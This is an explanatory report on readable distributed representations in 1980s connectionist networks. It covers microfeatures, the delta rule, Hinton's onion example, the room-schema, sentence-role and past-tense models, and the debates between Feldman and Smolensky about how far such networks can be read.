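# Readable distributed representations in 1980s connectionism and why opaque networks displaced them

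## What are distributed representations and microfeatures?

In a neural network, a distributed representation is a pattern of activity across many simple units that stands for one concept. Each unit also takes part in the patterns for many other concepts. A microfeature is the small property that a single unit stands for when it is active in such a pattern, such as "has no tail" in the pattern for a gorilla. Both terms come from connectionism, a research programme that flourished in the 1980s, in which researchers tried to explain perception, memory and thought using networks of simple connected units. In some connectionist networks, a person could say what a given unit stood for. This is mostly not possible in the far larger networks that came later, and some researchers are now trying to make it possible again.

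### Units, weights and training

A unit, also called a neuron, holds a single number, its activation, which often lies between 0 and 1. Connections run from unit to unit. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly the sending unit pushes the receiving unit up or down. To update a unit *j*, the network multiplies the activation *a* of every sending unit *i* by the weight *w* on its connection and adds up the results:

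net input of *j* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ

A fixed function then turns this sum into the new activation of *j*. The function may be a threshold, which switches the unit on only when the sum is large enough, or a smooth S-shaped curve.

Input units receive their activations from outside the network, and output units hold the network's answer. A network may also have hidden units between them, which connect only to other units inside the network.

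Training means adjusting the weights. The network starts with weights of zero or small random values, receives an example, and produces an output; a learning rule then compares this output with the right answer. One of the oldest such rules is the delta rule, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives in this form:

change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × activation of the sending unit

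If the output was too low, every active sender gets a slightly larger weight. Inactive senders keep the weights they had.

The delta rule needs a desired value for each unit it trains, and hidden units have none. Backpropagation solves this problem by computing how much every weight in the network contributed to the error at the output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) point out in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that the task does not specify what the hidden units should do, so the learning procedure has to determine when they are active, and therefore what they represent. Researchers then have to work out what the trained units mean, whereas a designer who picks the microfeatures by hand already knows.

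### The connectionists and what they were answering

The best-known connectionists of the 1980s belonged to the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) research group in San Diego, which the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland founded with their colleague Geoffrey Hinton. In December 1981 they decided to write a book about network models, which they expected to take six months. It became the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), whose contributors had trained in physics, neuroscience and molecular biology as well as psychology. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, credits the computer scientist Jerome Feldman with the word "connectionist".

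Connectionists were responding to symbolic artificial intelligence. Newell and Simon gave the classic statement of this view in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They held that a physical symbol system, meaning a machine that builds and manipulates structures of symbols, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. Such a program might store the sentence "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower" and apply a rule that derives "p" from any sentence of the form "p and q". Anyone can read the symbols and rules in the program. Psychologists had adopted much of this picture by the 1960s. McClelland describes the resulting view of the mind as a set of separate memory stores and discrete operations, with an executive controlling the sequence.

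Connectionists had two main complaints. The first was that serial programs need too many steps. Neurons work in milliseconds, so a mental act that takes a second has room for only about a hundred steps in a row, and a serial program needs far more than that even to recognise a word. The second was that ordinary perception weighs many weak clues at once. Suppose a reader sees W, O, R and then a smudged letter that could be R or K. Only K makes a word, so the reader sees a K. Rumelhart and McClelland describe a network that does this without using spelling rules. The units for W, O and R excite the unit for the word WORK, which in turn excites the unit for K until it suppresses the unit for R.

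Connectionists may have disagreed with symbolic artificial intelligence less deeply than the rhetoric of the time suggests. *Distributed Representations*, the 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that is the standard source on the subject, presents distributed representations as a way of implementing symbolic schemes in parallel hardware, with some useful properties that the schemes alone lack. It says that treating them as an alternative to those schemes is wrong.

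### One unit per concept, or many

The WORK network uses local representation, meaning that each letter and each word has its own unit. This is appealing because the network is laid out like the knowledge it represents, and anyone who knows the labels can follow what happens. Brain scientists call the extreme case a "grandmother neuron", a cell that fires when and only when a person thinks of her grandmother.

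Local schemes have trouble representing things whose parts or properties combine. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, uses the example of a big yellow Volkswagen. A network must either have a unit reserved for that combination or create one on the spot, which is difficult. Hinton and colleagues calculate that in a network of a million units, each connected to ten thousand others at random, the chance that at least one unit is connected to a particular set of six others is one in a million. There will therefore almost certainly be no unit available to represent a new concept that depends on those six.

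A distributed representation encodes a new concept as a new pattern over existing units. Ten on-off units can represent ten things if each unit stands for one, but they can form 1,024 different patterns. The usable number is smaller because patterns that are too similar interfere with each other. In a technique called coarse coding, each unit may respond to a broad range of things, while the combination of active units remains precise.

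The second difference, which matters more for what follows, is that distributed patterns can overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the similarities and differences between patterns encode the relationships between representations. When each animal has its own unit, the distance between the gorilla unit and the chimpanzee unit is a matter of convention, and neither unit's activity carries information about how the two animals are related. Overlap also affects learning, because whatever the network learns about one pattern will partly apply to every pattern that shares units with it.

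### Microfeatures, microinferences and the onion example

Hinton and colleagues describe a distributed memory as a very large set of plausible inference rules. Each active unit stands for a microfeature of the item, and each weight stands for a "microinference" from one microfeature to another. A positive weight from A to B means roughly "if A, then probably B". Any pattern satisfies some of these rules and violates others, and a memory is a pattern that violates them less than neighbouring patterns do. For example, if the units for "actor", "intelligent" and "politician" are switched on, the weights fill in the rest of the pattern and the network arrives at the person who fits best, even when one of the clues is wrong. The same process can also produce a plausible item that the network never stored. Remembering and reconstructing are therefore not sharply distinct in the network, which Hinton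 and colleagues count as a resemblance to human memory.

Their main example is about apes. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think gorillas are more likely to like them too. If they then learn that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, they will lower their estimate for gorillas. The chapter gives no numbers, but a small invented network can reproduce the effect. It has ten input units for microfeatures and one output unit for "likes onions", whose activation equals its net input. All weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.25.

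| Microfeature | Chimpanzee | Gorilla | Gibbon | Orangutan | Weight after the first fact | Weight after all three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has no tail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| has long arms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| hunts monkeys | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| fishes for termites | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| beats its chest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| grows a silver back | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
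| sings at dawn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| lives in pairs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| has red hair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.125 |
| lives alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.125 |
| *Output after the first fact* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| *Output after all three facts* | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | | |

The first fact is that chimpanzees like onions, so the desired output for the chimpanzee pattern is 1, but the actual output is 0. The delta rule therefore adds 0.25 to the weight of each of the four active units, and the chimpanzee pattern now yields 1. The gorilla pattern shares two of those units, so it yields 0.5, although the network has not been trained on whether gorillas like onions.

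The gibbon comes next. Its desired output is 0 but its pattern yields 0.5, so the weight from each of its four active units drops by 0.125. This lowers the gorilla's output to 0.25. It also lowers the chimpanzee's to 0.75, because the chimpanzee and gibbon share some of those units. The orangutan is then added, and after repeated training on all three facts the weights settle at the values in the last column. The chimpanzee is back at 1, the gibbon and orangutan are at 0, and the gorilla stays at 0.25, which is lower than after the first fact but higher than at the start, as Hinton and colleagues predict.

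All four animals have the same values in the top two rows, and this shared part of the pattern, rather than any single unit, represents the type "ape". The remaining rows distinguish one ape from another. Nothing in the first fact indicates whether it applies to apes in general or chimpanzees in particular, so the rule puts half of the new knowledge on each part of the pattern. The later facts move most of it to the rows specific to chimpanzees. If gibbons and orangutans had also liked onions, the two ape weights would have risen to 0.375 each and the gorilla's output to 0.75. Types can also overlap, since another subset of microfeatures might be common to all pets. More general types take fewer units to encode.

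With one unit per animal, this generalisation doesn't happen automatically. Training raises the weight from the chimpanzee unit but doesn't affect the gorilla unit, so the designer has to add another process, such as letting activation spread from each unit to its neighbours. Distributed representations generalise automatically, but only as sensibly as the choice of microfeatures allows. If a single microfeature that chimpanzees and gorillas share, "lives in Africa", replaced "fishes for termites" and "grows a silver back", the same training would leave the gorilla at 0.625. Hinton and colleagues listed the choice of patterns among the difficult problems still to solve, and they looked to learning procedures for the answer.

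In a full model, onions would also be a pattern, in a group of units for the thing liked. The pattern for chimpanzees would be in a separate group, for whoever does the liking.

### What it means to read a network

In this report, a unit or pattern is readable when a person can say what it stands for and that label predicts both when it is active and what it does. The second condition is needed because a label can look right and still predict nothing. A network is opaque when a person can inspect every unit and weight but still cannot give them labels of this kind.

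A person might try to read a network's single units, whole patterns, or weights. More often than one would expect, some of these are readable when others are not.

The individual units in the onion network are readable because somebody wrote their labels first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an animal network of this type as distributed at the level of the whole animal but local at the level of the feature. So a distributed representation can be easy to read, and a microfeature network is in a way a local scheme moved down one level. But Rumelhart and McClelland allow from the start that units may either correspond to conceptual primitives or have no particular meaning as individuals. Paul Smolensky, another member of the group, called the activity of such units "subsymbols".

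A whole pattern can be readable even when its individual units are not. An observer who has recorded the patterns for several concepts can recognise the gorilla pattern when it recurs, and can see that it is closer to the chimpanzee pattern than to the onion pattern, without having a label for any unit.

Weights are the hardest of the three to interpret. A weight can count as a readable microinference only if the units at both ends have labels, and even then it may mislead. For example, the last column of the table contains the rule "if it sings at dawn, it probably dislikes onions", but the network has no evidence about singing. That weight is negative because it helps to cancel the 0.25 that the gibbon inherits from the ape units, and it makes sense only together with the other weights. Hinton and colleagues write that it is easier to think one understands a network after putting in all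 the connections oneself, but that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

Their chapter also describes a network that learned its connection strengths instead of having them set by hand. It mapped 20 three-letter strings to 20 arbitrary meanings through a middle layer of 20 hidden units, with 1,200 connections to the layers on either side. The trained network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Each middle unit took part in many words and each word used many middle units, so no unit could be labeled with a single word. Removing one unit typically made several words slightly less reliable but wiped out none. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word. One figure shows the strength of every connection as a small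 black or white rectangle, but a reader could not tell from it what any of the middle units stands for.

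## What did the researchers of the 1980s expect to be able to read?

Hinton and colleagues open their chapter by granting that distributed representations are harder to think about than a scheme with one unit per concept. In their view, a more complicated scheme is worth considering only if it is more efficient or has interesting properties that the simple one cannot conveniently provide. They do not offer readability as a reason for using distributed representations.

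Coarse coding shows how large the cost can be. Suppose a group of *n* units has to encode an item with *k* continuous properties, such as the position and orientation of an edge. Each unit responds to a zone of radius *r* in the space of possible values. As the item moves along a straight line through that space, the code changes whenever it crosses the boundary of a zone, so the accuracy *a* of the code depends on how many zones the line cuts:

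*a* ∝ *n* *r*ᵏ⁻¹

An edge segment in three-dimensional space has six such properties, so doubling the radius of the zones makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. This works only while the items are sparse, because the code can't separate several items that fall into the same zone. With one unit for each small separate zone, accuracy grows only with the *k*th root of *n*, where *k* is the number of properties and *n* is the number of units. But doubling the radius also makes each unit less specific, so a person who inspects one learns less from it.

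For items that do not lie in a continuous space, Hinton and colleagues advise assigning a unit to a set of items, chosen so that belonging to it implies a lot about belonging to other sets. They do not require the set to have an English name. They do mention an earlier model by McClelland that had a unit for each individual item as well as feature units. The item's own unit served as a "handle" that made it easier to attach a name to the item, and easier for the builder to know what the network's parts stood for.

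The researchers expected people to go on reading the more abstract description. Psychologists already had semantic networks, which are diagrams of concepts joined by labelled relations, and production systems, which are lists of if-then rules. Distributed patterns were to implement such schemes, so a theorist could keep the diagram or the list and treat the units as the means of implementing it. But a distributed network can apply many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant, and Hinton and colleagues suspected that the higher-level schemes capture only the coarse features of what such a network can do.

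### The localist case

Some connectionists wanted to design networks whose units had stable meanings. Their centre was the University of Rochester, where Jerome Feldman worked. His *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986) illustrates the approach with a network, adapted from Shastri, that helps to order wine. The network has one unit for each concept and each property name. Intermediate units join them, and each switches on when two of its three inputs are active. If the main course is ham and its taste is needed, activation spreads from "ham" and "has taste". Only one intermediate unit receives both inputs, and it activates "salty". The links also work in the other direction, so "salty" and "pink" lead to "ham".

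Feldman says of this design that "everything is quite explicit", and one reason he likes it is that a specific model is relatively easy to state and test. He also reports that many scientists rejected such models because of that explicitness, since one can wire up any theory this way, much as one can design any circuit, and perhaps learn nothing about intelligence in general. He treats the disagreement as partly one of scientific taste.

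He did not believe that the brain has one neuron per concept. The daily death of neurons does not rule the idea out, since three or five copies of each unit would guard against it. The real obstacle is the number of things to represent. Vision is sensitive to at least six local properties, among them orientation, hue and depth. With ten values each they form a million combinations, and the eye delivers about a million points, so one unit per combination per point would take 10¹² units. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Feldman's remedy is to tune each unit finely to one property and coarsely to the rest. For *K* properties with *N* values each, where a coarse step spans *D* values, a point then needs

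*K* × *N* × (*N*/*D*)ᴷ⁻¹

units. With *D* = 5 this comes to 6 × 10 × 2⁵ = 1,920 instead of a million. A unit of this kind still has a label, though a clumsier one, such as "exactly this size and roughly this orientation".

He objected to spreading concepts further because of cross-talk, the confusion that arises when two patterns share units. In one of his examples, every concept is a pattern over the whole memory, and a person sees Grandmother at the White House. The two patterns overlap and the network garbles them. A simpler example is a network that multiplies whole numbers and represents 2 by the units "less than 3" and "even". If 1 and 4 are both present, 1 switches on "less than 3" and 4 switches on "even". The network then also represents 2, which nobody entered, and may answer 8 instead of 4.

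The two camps may have disagreed less than their vocabulary suggests. Feldman cites an analysis by David Willshaw in which a memory of a million shared units stays reliable only if each concept activates about 20 of them. Feldman remarks that this is suspiciously close to his own compact code. He also complains that people used "distributed representation" for everything from a hologram to a pair of units. The argument continued after the 1980s. *Representation in the Brain* (Roy, Perlovsky, Besold and colleagues, 2018) has a separate section on localist representation, which opens with a paper by Feldman.

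### Smolensky's levels

Paul Smolensky describes a drawback of labelled units in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He observes that the Rochester units were often small computers running a few lines of code. Like symbolic programs, they combined simple meanings with complicated operations. In the networks he prefers, the operations are very simple, and he argues that the meanings must then be complicated. A unit that stands for an ordinary word, linked to others by strength of association, may account for how quickly people name a word, but not for how they answer a question or judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

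He therefore distinguishes three levels at which one can describe a mind:

- At the *conceptual* level are the concepts that people consciously use, such as "coffee". In a network these correspond to patterns over many units.
- At the *subconceptual* level are the subsymbols, the activations of single units.
- At the *neural* level are real neurons, about which he thought too little was known to build models of language or problem solving.

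Unlike a symbolic program, a distributed network cannot be described exactly in terms of concepts, only unit by unit. To describe it in concepts, the analyst has to "amalgamate, so to speak, the subsymbols into symbols" and then work out how whole patterns affect one another. The resulting description is a good approximation when the network follows a memorised rule step by step, but a rough one for what Smolensky calls intuition, which includes perception, fluent speech and practically all skilled performance. He compares the conceptual description to classical mechanics and the unit-level description to quantum mechanics, since classical mechanics is also accurate enough under some conditions and fails under others.

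In *Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain*, Smolensky (1987) argued that the rules of a symbolic program operate on the items that have meanings, whereas the rules of a distributed network govern single activations and the meanings belong to patterns of activation. One needs the lower level to define the network and the higher level to understand what it means. On this view, an analyst who cannot find a word for a unit has not necessarily missed anything.

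Smolensky admitted that the higher-level reading would be hard. One of his doubts about the whole approach is that connectionist models are "quite difficult to analyze" for the high-level properties that matter to a theory of human competence. One reason is that each connection, like a microinference, is a soft constraint that the others can override, so only the whole set has consequences. He imagines asking a physicist to predict the paths of 20 particular particles in a gas of 10,000, with 10,000 different masses and 500,000 different forces between them. A physicist would assume equal masses and random forces and compute an average. Someone studying a network can't do that, because the network's knowledge is stored in its particular weights.

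He did express one hope close to today's ambition of reading trained networks. Nobody knew in general which properties the units should represent, and he saw three ways to find out. Modellers could borrow properties from existing theories, as Rumelhart and McClelland had done for their model of English past tenses. They could work backwards from human behaviour, such as similarity judgments, to the patterns that would produce it. Or they could train a network and study its hidden units. If that analysis succeeded, he wrote, "we can perhaps obtain principles of subconceptual representation". He wanted a theory of how minds encode a subject, and he judged that all three methods had so far had "at best modest success".

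Richard Belew, a computer scientist who wrote one of the commentaries printed with Smolensky's article, thought connectionist models were at a disadvantage as science. Researchers can write symbolic models in something like language, which makes them easy to share, and so they are apt to consider them more scientific. Belew advised researchers to learn the mathematics. Smolensky argued that even if a speaker's knowledge of a language is a huge mass of connection strengths, the science of language should still consist, as far as possible, of laws stated in words rather than tables of weights. So he expected to be able to read the laws more than any particular network.

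### Coffee with and without the cup

Smolensky's best-known example answers a philosophical objection from Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that thoughts are built from parts, as sentences are, and that connectionist models lack such parts. Smolensky replied that distributed patterns do have parts, and he found them with a method Pylyshyn had suggested in a debate at the 1984 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. The method subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee, and the remainder should be the pattern for coffee.

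The first six microfeatures and the cup columns in the table below follow Smolensky. He says one could equally start from a can, a tree or a man with coffee. The entries for the can are invented to show what happens when one starts there.

| Microfeature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Coffee, from the cup | Can with coffee | Can without coffee | Coffee, from the can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
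| upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| brown liquid with flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| brown liquid contacting porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| burnt odor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| metal cylinder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dry brown powder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
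| brown powder touching metal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The subtraction works, but it gives two different sets of microfeatures for coffee, which share only the smell. One set includes the curved sides that the cup gives the liquid. "Brown liquid contacting porcelain" belongs to neither the cup nor the coffee alone, since it is active only when the two are together. So the microfeatures that make up "coffee" depend on context, even though each unit in the table keeps its label. Smolensky's networks represent this context inside the symbol, through the choice of active units, whereas the context of the word "coffee" in a sentence is the words around it.

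A reader therefore has no single pattern to look up. The coffee patterns have a family resemblance, and Smolensky holds that the network treats them alike because of the microfeatures they share. The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine, who also commented on the article, objected that the parts an analyst finds in a pattern explain nothing unless the network's operations depend on them, and that if the operations do depend on them, the network merely implements a symbolic program. Shared microfeatures at least partly answer this objection, because they do affect later processing, though only approximately in the way a symbol would. Smolensky was also developing a more exact way to combine parts, the tensor product.

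Two other commentators, Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields, asked why a theorist could not simply stipulate what each pattern means and then calculate the network's behaviour in terms of concepts, to whatever precision the theorist was willing to work for. The coffee example doesn't rule this out, but it does show that the dictionary of patterns and meanings would need an entry for coffee in every setting, and it seems unlikely that anyone would write one.

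The example is also easier to read than it should be under Smolensky's theory, because every row of the table is a phrase in plain English. Smolensky concedes that "we should really use subconceptual features", but the features he takes from the past-tense model also have names, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which a phonetician could read. His examples come from networks whose designers chose the units, so they give little idea of what a subsymbol without a name would look like.

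### Rules inside the network, or only in its behaviour

A person reading a network might look for rules as well as concepts. Mark Derthick and David Plaut (1986), in *Is Distributed Connectionism Compatible with the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis?*, divided networks into those that contain explicit rules, those that follow rules without containing them, and those that do neither. This division separates what one can find inside a network from what one can say about its behaviour.

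A network with explicit rules has the most to read. Smolensky describes how such a network could store "if this condition holds, do that" as a pattern. When the condition appears, the connections restore the rest of the pattern and the network carries out the action. Anyone who knows the code can read the stored rule. He notes that almost no existing distributed network did this, with a 1985 system by David Touretzky and Hinton as the notable exception.

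A network that he built with Riley in 1984 shows how a network can follow a rule that isn't stored in any one part of it. It answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance goes up. One group of units represents whether each quantity rises, falls or stays the same. Each unit in a second group stands for a combination of changes that the laws of the circuit allow, such as "resistance up, current unchanged, voltage up". No single unit or weight holds Ohm's law, which relates current, voltage and resistance. Yet given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always answers as the law requires. Given contradictory information, it satisfies as many constraints as it can and breaks the law where it must. A reader who knows the rule can therefore predict the network's answers under good conditions, but not outside them. The labels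 on the units are more informative there, and this network has them only because its designers built in its expertise by hand.

A network that neither contains rules nor follows any can't be summarized even this way. The 1986 chapter's network, which linked 20 letter strings to 20 meanings, seems to be such a case, because the pairings were arbitrary and no rule describes them more briefly than a list does. Its middle units have no labels, so a reader has only the list, the weights, and a record of which errors appear when a unit is removed.

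## How did networks with hand-chosen microfeatures work?

The designer of such a network lists properties, gives each property or small combination of properties its own unit, and decides which units are active for every item the network will process. A learning rule or a formula then determines the weights. Researchers built several well-known networks this way between 1981 and 1986. All have labelled units, but they differ a good deal in how much a reader can learn from their weights.

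### People and rooms

Hinton's 1981 chapter *Implementing Semantic Networks in Parallel Hardware* describes an early example. Hinton wrote each fact as a triple of a first item, a relation and a second item, and gave each position its own group of units. A person was a pattern of microfeatures over one of these groups, and a relation such as "has father" was also a pattern, whereas the obvious design would give each person a single unit and each relation a labelled connection. A further group of units linked the three patterns. Given two of them, the network could fill in the third. Because similar people had overlapping patterns, a fact about one partly carried over to the others, as in the onion example.

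The easiest of these networks to read describes rooms. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986) presented it in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* to model schemata, the psychologist's term for general knowledge such as what a kitchen usually contains. They chose 40 descriptors, including "sofa", "oven", "ceiling" and "very small", and gave each one a unit. They then asked two people to imagine several offices, living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms, and to say which descriptors applied to each room. This produced 16 descriptions of each kind of room, or 80 in all.

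They could have trained the network on these descriptions, but they calculated the weights directly. The weight between units *i* and *j* is

*w*ᵢⱼ = ln [ *P*(both on) × *P*(both off) / ( *P*(only *i* on) × *P*(only *j* on) ) ]

Suppose, with invented figures, that "oven" and "refrigerator" both apply in 15 of the 80 descriptions, neither applies in 63, and each applies once without the other. The weight between them is then ln(15 × 63), or about 6.9. Descriptors that occur independently get a weight of 0, and those that occur together less often than chance would predict get a negative weight. Each unit also has a constant input, which is positive if its descriptor applies to most rooms and negative if it applies to few.

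To use the network, the researchers fixed "ceiling" and one other unit at 1 and let the remaining units update one at a time. A unit moves towards 1 if its net input is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. Each such step raises a total that they call goodness of fit:

*G* = Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ + Σᵢ *input*ᵢ *a*ᵢ

The network stops when no single change would raise *G* further. With "oven" fixed, it ended with 15 active units, including "stove", "toaster", "coffeepot", "clock" and "small", which fairly describes an ordinary kitchen. Forty on-off units have about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, but when the researchers fixed one descriptor, the network settled into only five of them, one for each kind of room. With "bed" and "sofa" both fixed, it produced a mixture, a bedroom that had an easy chair and was large instead of medium-sized.

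No unit stands for "kitchen", and nothing in the network stores the kitchen pattern as such, but a reader who sees the 15 active labels will still recognise a kitchen. The weights are readable too, since each one summarises how often two descriptors went together, and anyone can check it against the 80 descriptions. But the researchers built in this readability by choosing the descriptors themselves. They also adjusted the data slightly to bring out certain points, and say that the exercise was not meant as a formal experiment. They concede that "television" is rather large for a microfeature, and that in a more realistic network it would itself be a pattern over many units.

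### Who did what to whom

Labels also helped researchers notice a trained network's mistakes. McClelland and Kawamoto (1986), in *Mechanisms of Sentence Processing*, trained a network to use word order and meaning together to assign roles such as instrument. The rock is the instrument in "The boy broke the window with the rock", but in "The boy broke the window with the curtain", the curtain probably belongs to the window.

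They described every noun by eight properties, such as whether it is human, soft, fragile or pointed, and every verb by seven, such as whether somebody acts and what touches what. The values of these properties are the microfeatures, 25 for nouns and 25 for verbs. Each input unit stands for a pair of microfeatures in one position of the sentence, such as "the subject is hard and fragile". It comes on with probability 0.85 if both values are present, 0.5 if one is, and 0.15 if neither is. The researchers made the input noisy on purpose because units that respond to partial matches help a network to generalise. The 4 × 25 × 25 = 2,500 output units form four blocks, one for each role: agent, patient (the thing acted on), instrument, and modifier of the patient. Each unit in the first three blocks combines one value of the verb with one value of the noun that fills the role, while each unit in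 the modifier block combines one value of the modified noun with one value of the noun that modifies it. To identify the instrument, a reader adds up the activity for each noun value in the instrument block and gets a profile, such as "nonhuman, hard, small, tool".

The training sentences came from 19 patterns such as "The human hit the thing with the hitter", with eight sentences from each. After 50 passes through them, the network switched on about 85 of the roughly 100 output units that should be on, and wrongly switched on about 15 of the other 2,400. It did only slightly worse on new sentences. It also used word order when no other cue was available. In all 12 sentences in which one person hits another, the profile in the agent block was closer to the person named first, even though "boy" and "girl" differ only in gender.

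The labels on the output units made the network's mistakes interpretable, where otherwise they would be just a few wrong numbers among 2,500. The designers had coded "ball" as soft, but given "The ball broke the vase", the network produced a hard ball, because everything else that broke objects in its training sentences was hard. "The doll moved" produced something like an animate doll in the agent block, because the people and animals that moved in training were agents. For "The bat broke the window", the network put a flying bat in the agent block and a baseball bat in the instrument block, where a person would normally settle on one reading.

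McClelland and Kawamoto explain the hard ball by citing the training sentences rather than any weights. Their description of the input implies a little over 1,000 input units, and therefore about 2.6 million weights between the input and the output. They acknowledge that some of their microfeatures nearly give the answer. One verb property, for instance, directly specifies whether there is an agent. They would have preferred a network that learned its own microfeatures through backpropagation, but they had not built one. Their network was also limited to short sentences, and McClelland (1987) notes that it could process only one clause at a time.

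### From a verb to 460 units

The best-known and most disputed network of this kind modeled how children learn the English past tense. Children often say "came" correctly at first, then start to say "comed" or "camed", and later return to "came". Many linguists took these errors as evidence that the child has learned a rule, "add -ed", and applies it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland set out to show in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* that a network with no stored rule would go through the same stages.

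The model takes the sound of a verb's root as input and outputs the sound of its past tense. The main difficulty was representing words of any length on a fixed set of units. According to the introduction to *Psychological Processes*, the part of the 1986 book that contains the chapter, an early version could handle only consonant-vowel-consonant verbs, and the researchers needed two years to find something better.

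They began by splitting each word into overlapping triples of speech sounds, which they called Wickelphones after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, who had proposed the idea. With # for the edge of a word, "dig" becomes #di, dig and ig#. The triples need no position numbers, since in practice only one word fits a given set. But 35 speech sounds give 42,875 possible triples, and a network with one input and one output unit for each would need about two billion connections. It would also generalise badly, because "dig" and "big" would share only one triple.

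So they broke the triples down further. Their code describes each sound by its value on four dimensions:

- whether it is an interrupted consonant, a continuous consonant or a vowel;
- a subdivision of these, such as stop or nasal for interrupted consonants and high or low for vowels;
- whether the speaker makes it at the front, middle or back of the mouth;
- whether it is voiced or voiceless, or, for a vowel, long or short.

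A Wickelfeature combines one value of the middle sound with one value of each neighbour. In "dig", the *d* is an interrupted consonant, a stop, middle and voiced. The *i* is a vowel, high, front and short. The *g* is an interrupted consonant, a stop, back and voiced. The middle triple therefore activates these 16 units:

| Values taken from *d* and *g* | *i* as vowel | *i* as high | *i* as front | *i* as short |
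|---|---|---|---|---|
| type of sound | interrupted, vowel, interrupted | interrupted, high, interrupted | interrupted, front, interrupted | interrupted, short, interrupted |
| subdivision | stop, vowel, stop | stop, high, stop | stop, front, stop | stop, short, stop |
| place | middle, vowel, back | middle, high, back | middle, front, back | middle, short, back |
| voicing | voiced, vowel, voiced | voiced, high, voiced | voiced, front, voiced | voiced, short, voiced |

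Both neighbours always contribute a value from the same dimension. Rumelhart and McClelland dropped mixed combinations, such as "stop, vowel, voiced", as redundant, which left 260 units for triples inside a word. Another 100 units for the beginning of a word and 100 for the end brought the total to 460. The triples #di and ig# also activate 16 units each, so the whole verb activates 48, many of which it now shares with "big".

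Finally, they blurred the code. For each active Wickelfeature, the program also switches on most of those that differ from it in one neighbour. It picks the extra units at random but uses the same ones every time the triple occurs. More overlap makes the network generalise faster but makes similar verbs harder to distinguish.

### Weights, decoding and the three stages

Every input unit connects to every output unit, so there are 460 × 460 = 211,600 weights, all starting at zero. There are no hidden units. An output unit comes on with probability

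*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*net* − *θ*)/*T*))

where *net* is its net input, *θ* is its threshold and *T* is a constant, 200 in these simulations, that makes the response more random as it rises. If the unit is off when it should be on, the learning rule adds 1 to the weight from every active input and takes 1 off the threshold. If it is on when it should be off, the rule does the reverse.

The network outputs a set of Wickelfeatures, often with some errors, and a separate decoding network turns this set back into sounds. Candidate words or triples compete for the active units, and each candidate's strength depends on how many active units it alone accounts for. For most of the study, the researchers supplied the candidates. For "give", these were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". They estimated that letting the decoder consider every possible string throughout training would have taken more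 than three years of computer time.

They trained the network first on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, such as "come", "go" and "take". After ten passes it did well on these. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and continued for another 190 passes. Performance on the irregular verbs from the first ten dropped at once. Until about the thirtieth pass, forms like "comed" and "camed" were together stronger than the correct forms. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

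The network also resembled children in some finer details. It tended to leave verbs ending in *t* or *d* unchanged, as preschool children do. Early in training, it produced far more errors like "comed" than like "camed", and the difference narrowed as training went on, roughly as one study of children had found.

The harder test used 86 rarer verbs that were not in the network's training data, and this time the decoder could search over any string of sounds. The table groups the verbs by which forms reached a strength of 0.2, the researchers' threshold for a response, and gives the number in each group.

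| Forms that reached the threshold | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|
| only the correct one | 48 | 1 |
| the correct one and at least one other | 12 | 2 |
| only incorrect ones | 6 | 11 |
| none | 6 | 0 |
| *Total* | 72 | 14 |

The network turned "dig" into "digged" and "catch" into "catched", as a child might. It produced both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep", and both "clung" and "clinged" for "cling", so it had learned some of the smaller patterns among irregular verbs. It also made odd errors, doubling the ending in "typted" and "stepted" and giving "membled" as well as "mailed" for "mail". No form reached the threshold for "jump" or "pump". Rumelhart and McClelland reply that children are not perfect either. In a classic experiment, young children gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time. This is a reasonable defence of "digged" but not of "membled",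 which they agree a person is unlikely to say.

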